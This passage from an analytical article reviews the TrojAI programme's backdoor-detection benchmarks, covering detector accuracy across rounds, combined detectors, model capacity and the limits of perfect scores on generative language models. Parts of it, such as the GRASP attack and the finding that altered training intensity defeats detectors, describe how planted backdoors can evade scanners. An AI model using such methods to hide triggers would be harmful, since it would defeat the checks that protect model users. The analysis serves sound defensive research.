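| December 2020 | SRI | Slight success | Fairly good | Slight success |
| December 2020 | Purdue | Good for some entries | Good | Poor |
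| February 2021 | SRI | Poor | Poor | Good |
| February 2021 | Purdue | Good for some entries | Fair | Good |

Purdue's later entries worked on a wider range of models, which Reese and colleagues see as progress. Those entries did well on earlier rounds, and the team already had the training models from those rounds when it built the entries. A buyer needs a detector that works on models nobody has seen yet, but none of the entries did well on a later round than the one it was built for.

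These results are in cross-entropy, which makes them hard to interpret. A detector could rank the models of another round quite well and still get a poor cross-entropy because its probabilities were poorly calibrated. AUCs would have shown how much of the failure was due to calibration.

A detector can still work when only the trigger changes. Linear weight classification did no better than chance in the February 2023 round, but other things besides the trigger had changed in that round. When only the trigger was new, the method still worked on clothing classifiers with sorted weights.

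Some detectors rely on a side effect of how attackers usually train a backdoor. Gradient-based searches work partly because a poisoned model also responds to patterns close to the trigger, which helps guide the search. TrojAI researchers built an attack called GRASP that alters how quickly the model's output changes around triggered inputs. Reese and colleagues report that it evaded gradient-based detectors without making the backdoor less effective. A backdoor therefore doesn't need the property these detectors rely on. In the study that varied training intensity on text classifiers, both gentler and harsher training than usual could also hide a backdoor.

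### Which models the detectors got wrong

NIST researchers looked for properties of the scanned models that made detection harder. For each of the better detectors in a round, they trained a decision tree to predict which models the detector would classify correctly, then measured how much each property contributed to the prediction.

Over many rounds, the detectors' accuracy depended little on which well-known architecture or dataset NIST had used, and much more on training settings such as the learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. Detection tended to be harder on models with few classes, and the teams did badly on newer architectures. These results are not reassuring for someone with a new language model, who may not know its training settings.

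The individual findings are less solid than the overall pattern. The models in the February 2021 round could have had about 900 million combinations of properties, but the analysis covered only about 300 models. In the round on Android apps, detectors were right 60% of the time about models with less than half their data poisoned, and 90% of the time about the rest. But the 60% is based on only 20 of the 2,400 results. Since the round had 120 models, there were 20 detectors, and the 20 results must all be for a single model.

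A separate study by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory applied causal-inference software to two rounds. In the February 2021 image round, the best detector was more confident about poisoned models with two triggers than about those with one, though a real attacker usually needs only one. In both rounds, the analysis also linked detection to adversarial training, which NIST had added for other reasons. If that link is real, a developer who trains a model to resist adversarial examples could unintentionally make a backdoor in it harder to find.

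The benchmark's backdoors were also unusually reliable, because NIST left out many models whose backdoors failed too often. Kristopher Reese, TrojAI's programme manager, estimated in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* that some of the models had attack success rates of 90% to 95%.

### Combining detectors from different teams

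If detectors rely on different properties, combining several might reduce the dependence on any one property. For each of the first 11 rounds, the Johns Hopkins researchers took each team's best entry and trained a set of decision trees to combine the entries' answers. When tested on models left out of the trees' training, the combination had a lower cross-entropy than the best single entry in 10 of the 11 rounds.

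| Round | Best single entry | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020, images | 0.324 | 0.334 |
| February 2021, images | 0.322 | 0.228 |
| March 2021, sentiment | 0.252 | 0.134 |
| August 2022, object detection | 0.247 | 0.210 |

The teams' detectors must have made partly different mistakes, or had different calibration problems, which the trees could learn to correct. AUCs would have helped separate these explanations. The trees also learned from labelled models from the same round they were tested on, so their results show that a defender with such models can gain a lot by combining detectors, but not that the combination would work on another round. For instance, if all the detectors rely on fixed triggers, combining them won't help against a trigger that varies.

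### Does a larger model hide a backdoor better?

Language models have far more parameters than the early image classifiers, and several researchers suspect that a backdoor can hide in capacity a model doesn't need for its ordinary task. TrojAI included two studies of capacity.

The first used toy networks that sort dots on a plane into orange and blue. The backdoor was a small region where the dots had the wrong colour. A layer of eight neurons has 256 combinations of active and inactive neurons, and the researchers measured how evenly a network spread the dots over these combinations. They expected a backdoored network to use more of its capacity because it has an extra region to represent. In one test, enlarging the region by a factor of 2.25 increased the difference from a clean network by a factor of 2.24 for one class and 2.37 for the other.

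With dots arranged in a spiral, however, the differences were as small as about 0.03. Retraining the same network from different random weights changed the measure by about 0.46, so a difference that small could not be attributed to a backdoor. For comparison, the method also needs a clean network trained for the same task.

The second study examined four image classifiers from the February 2021 round, one clean and three poisoned. Some levels of use appeared only in the poisoned models, mostly in the early layers. With only one clean model for comparison, this could easily be a coincidence. The measurements took about 24 minutes and 141 gigabytes of memory for a single image classifier, so repeating them on a large language model would take a lot of computation.

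Neither study measured how a detector's accuracy changes as capacity grows, so the suspicion remains plausible but largely untested. Huster and colleagues suggest that developers could use models no larger than their task requires, which might make backdoors easier to spot. This could work for a road-sign classifier, but it is much less practical for a language model that people buy because it can do many things.

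### Obsolete methods with perfect scores

The final TrojAI report seems to contradict itself about language models. Reese and colleagues write in the summary that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", but the results section lists two teams with an AUC of 1.00 on generative language models, higher than any team's score for trigger reconstruction on image classifiers.

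Reese sounded more hopeful in the SIGNAL Media interview, before the report came out. He said the programme had produced more than 150 publications, and he hoped it would lead to "anti-virus" software for AI models. He also wanted an organisation to test models before use, much as Underwriters Laboratories tests the safety of electrical products.

Much of the contradiction arises because the two statements describe different models. The perfect scores come from the April 2024 round, where the poisoned models gave fixed responses. The summary is about attacks with subtler triggers, such as an abstract concept or the course of a conversation. In the October 2024 round, after NIST had stopped using fixed responses, the submitted detectors had AUCs below 0.6 and cross-entropies above 1.0.

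TrojAI's evaluations stopped at about seven billion parameters, so a large increase in model size can't explain the fall from 1.00 to below 0.6. The change in the attack is a more likely cause. Two other differences could also explain the fall: the October models had been trained to follow instructions, and the two rounds had very different numbers of test models.

The April round had only 12 test models. If half were clean, as was typical for TrojAI, an AUC of 1.00 means that some cut-off would have separated the six poisoned models from the six clean ones. A detector with a false-alarm rate of p has a (1 − p)⁶ chance of flagging none of six clean models, which is 5% when p is 39%. A perfect result on six clean models is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a detector that wrongly flags up to 39% of clean models. By the same calculation, it could miss up to 39% of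 poisoned ones.

BAIT's other tests narrow this range. It raised one false alarm on about 60 clean models, which puts the upper limit on its false alarm rate at around 8%. But most of those models came from BAIT's developers, who used one kind of attack. To show that the rate is below 1%, a detector would have to test 299 clean models in a row without a false alarm.

The summary also refers to "today's massive AI models", but the scores are weak evidence of how well detectors work on those. The largest models of known size that BAIT was tested on had 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as TrojAI's, and Microsoft's scanner was tested on models with up to 14 billion. BAIT's developers also scanned GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose size OpenAI has not published. BAIT's perfect score on the larger models comes from testing only 20 of them.

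"Computationally infeasible" is too strong for backdoors with fixed targets, since BAIT scanned even the larger models in under two hours. The phrase fits better when the target has no fixed wording.

However, Reese and colleagues also call trigger reconstruction arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew in the later rounds. By then, NIST was supplying far fewer of the labelled models that weight analysis needs to learn from. Trigger reconstruction may have done better because of that shortage, rather than because it works well on large models.

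### Six changes at once

At least six things changed between the early image tests and the recent tests on generative models, so the weaker results on language models may not be due to the move from images to text. The table lists each change with the comparison that comes closest to isolating it.

| Factor | Early image tests | Recent generative tests | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Pixels | Tokens | None that leaves the architecture unchanged |
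| Output | One label | Free text | On object detectors, adapted image scanners had an accuracy of 0.61 and the rebuilt ODSCAN 0.94 |
| Architecture | Mostly convolutional networks | Transformers | Linear weight classification had AUCs of 0.96 to 1.00 on three architectures in one image round |
| Size | Up to many millions of parameters | Up to 70 billion | BAIT's average AUC was 0.98 on its main set and 1.00 on larger models |
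| Attack | Mostly fixed patches and filters | Phrases, dates, input length, changes of meaning | Harsher training alone cut a meta-classifier's detection rate from 100% to 0% |
| Reference models | Up to 1,000 | About a dozen | On clothing classifiers, 20 were enough for an AUC above 0.95 with sorted weights |

The comparison for the attack is the best controlled, because the classifiers had the same architecture, data and trigger and differed only in the intensity of training. It also shows the largest fall in the table. These were small text classifiers, so a detector can fail completely even on models that aren't generative. This is an extreme case, though, and the scores of other detectors in that study fell much less.

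The evidence on the effect of output type is weaker because object detectors also differ from image classifiers in architecture. Still, the adapted scanners failed for reasons that come directly from the output, such as the number of boxes a trigger might affect. The effect of switching from pixels to tokens is the hardest to assess, because Purdue did about equally well on both only after rebuilding its search, and the networks had changed too.

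The last row of the table shows why a single result may not hold for other models. Twenty reference models were enough for small networks that classify pictures of clothes, but a model with billions of weights may need many more. The effects of model size and the number of reference models can't simply be added together.

Researchers could run a better experiment by planting the same trigger in two copies of one language model, training one copy to give a label and the other to write free text, and running the same detector on both. Any difference in the detector's results would then have to come from the type of output. The Johns Hopkins researchers similarly recommend that future rounds vary fewer settings at a time. The main obstacle is computing time. Even one of TrojAI's simpler image classifiers took 5 to 10 hours to train on an A100, a processor built for AI work, so a set of 300 would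 take 1,500 to 3,000 hours.
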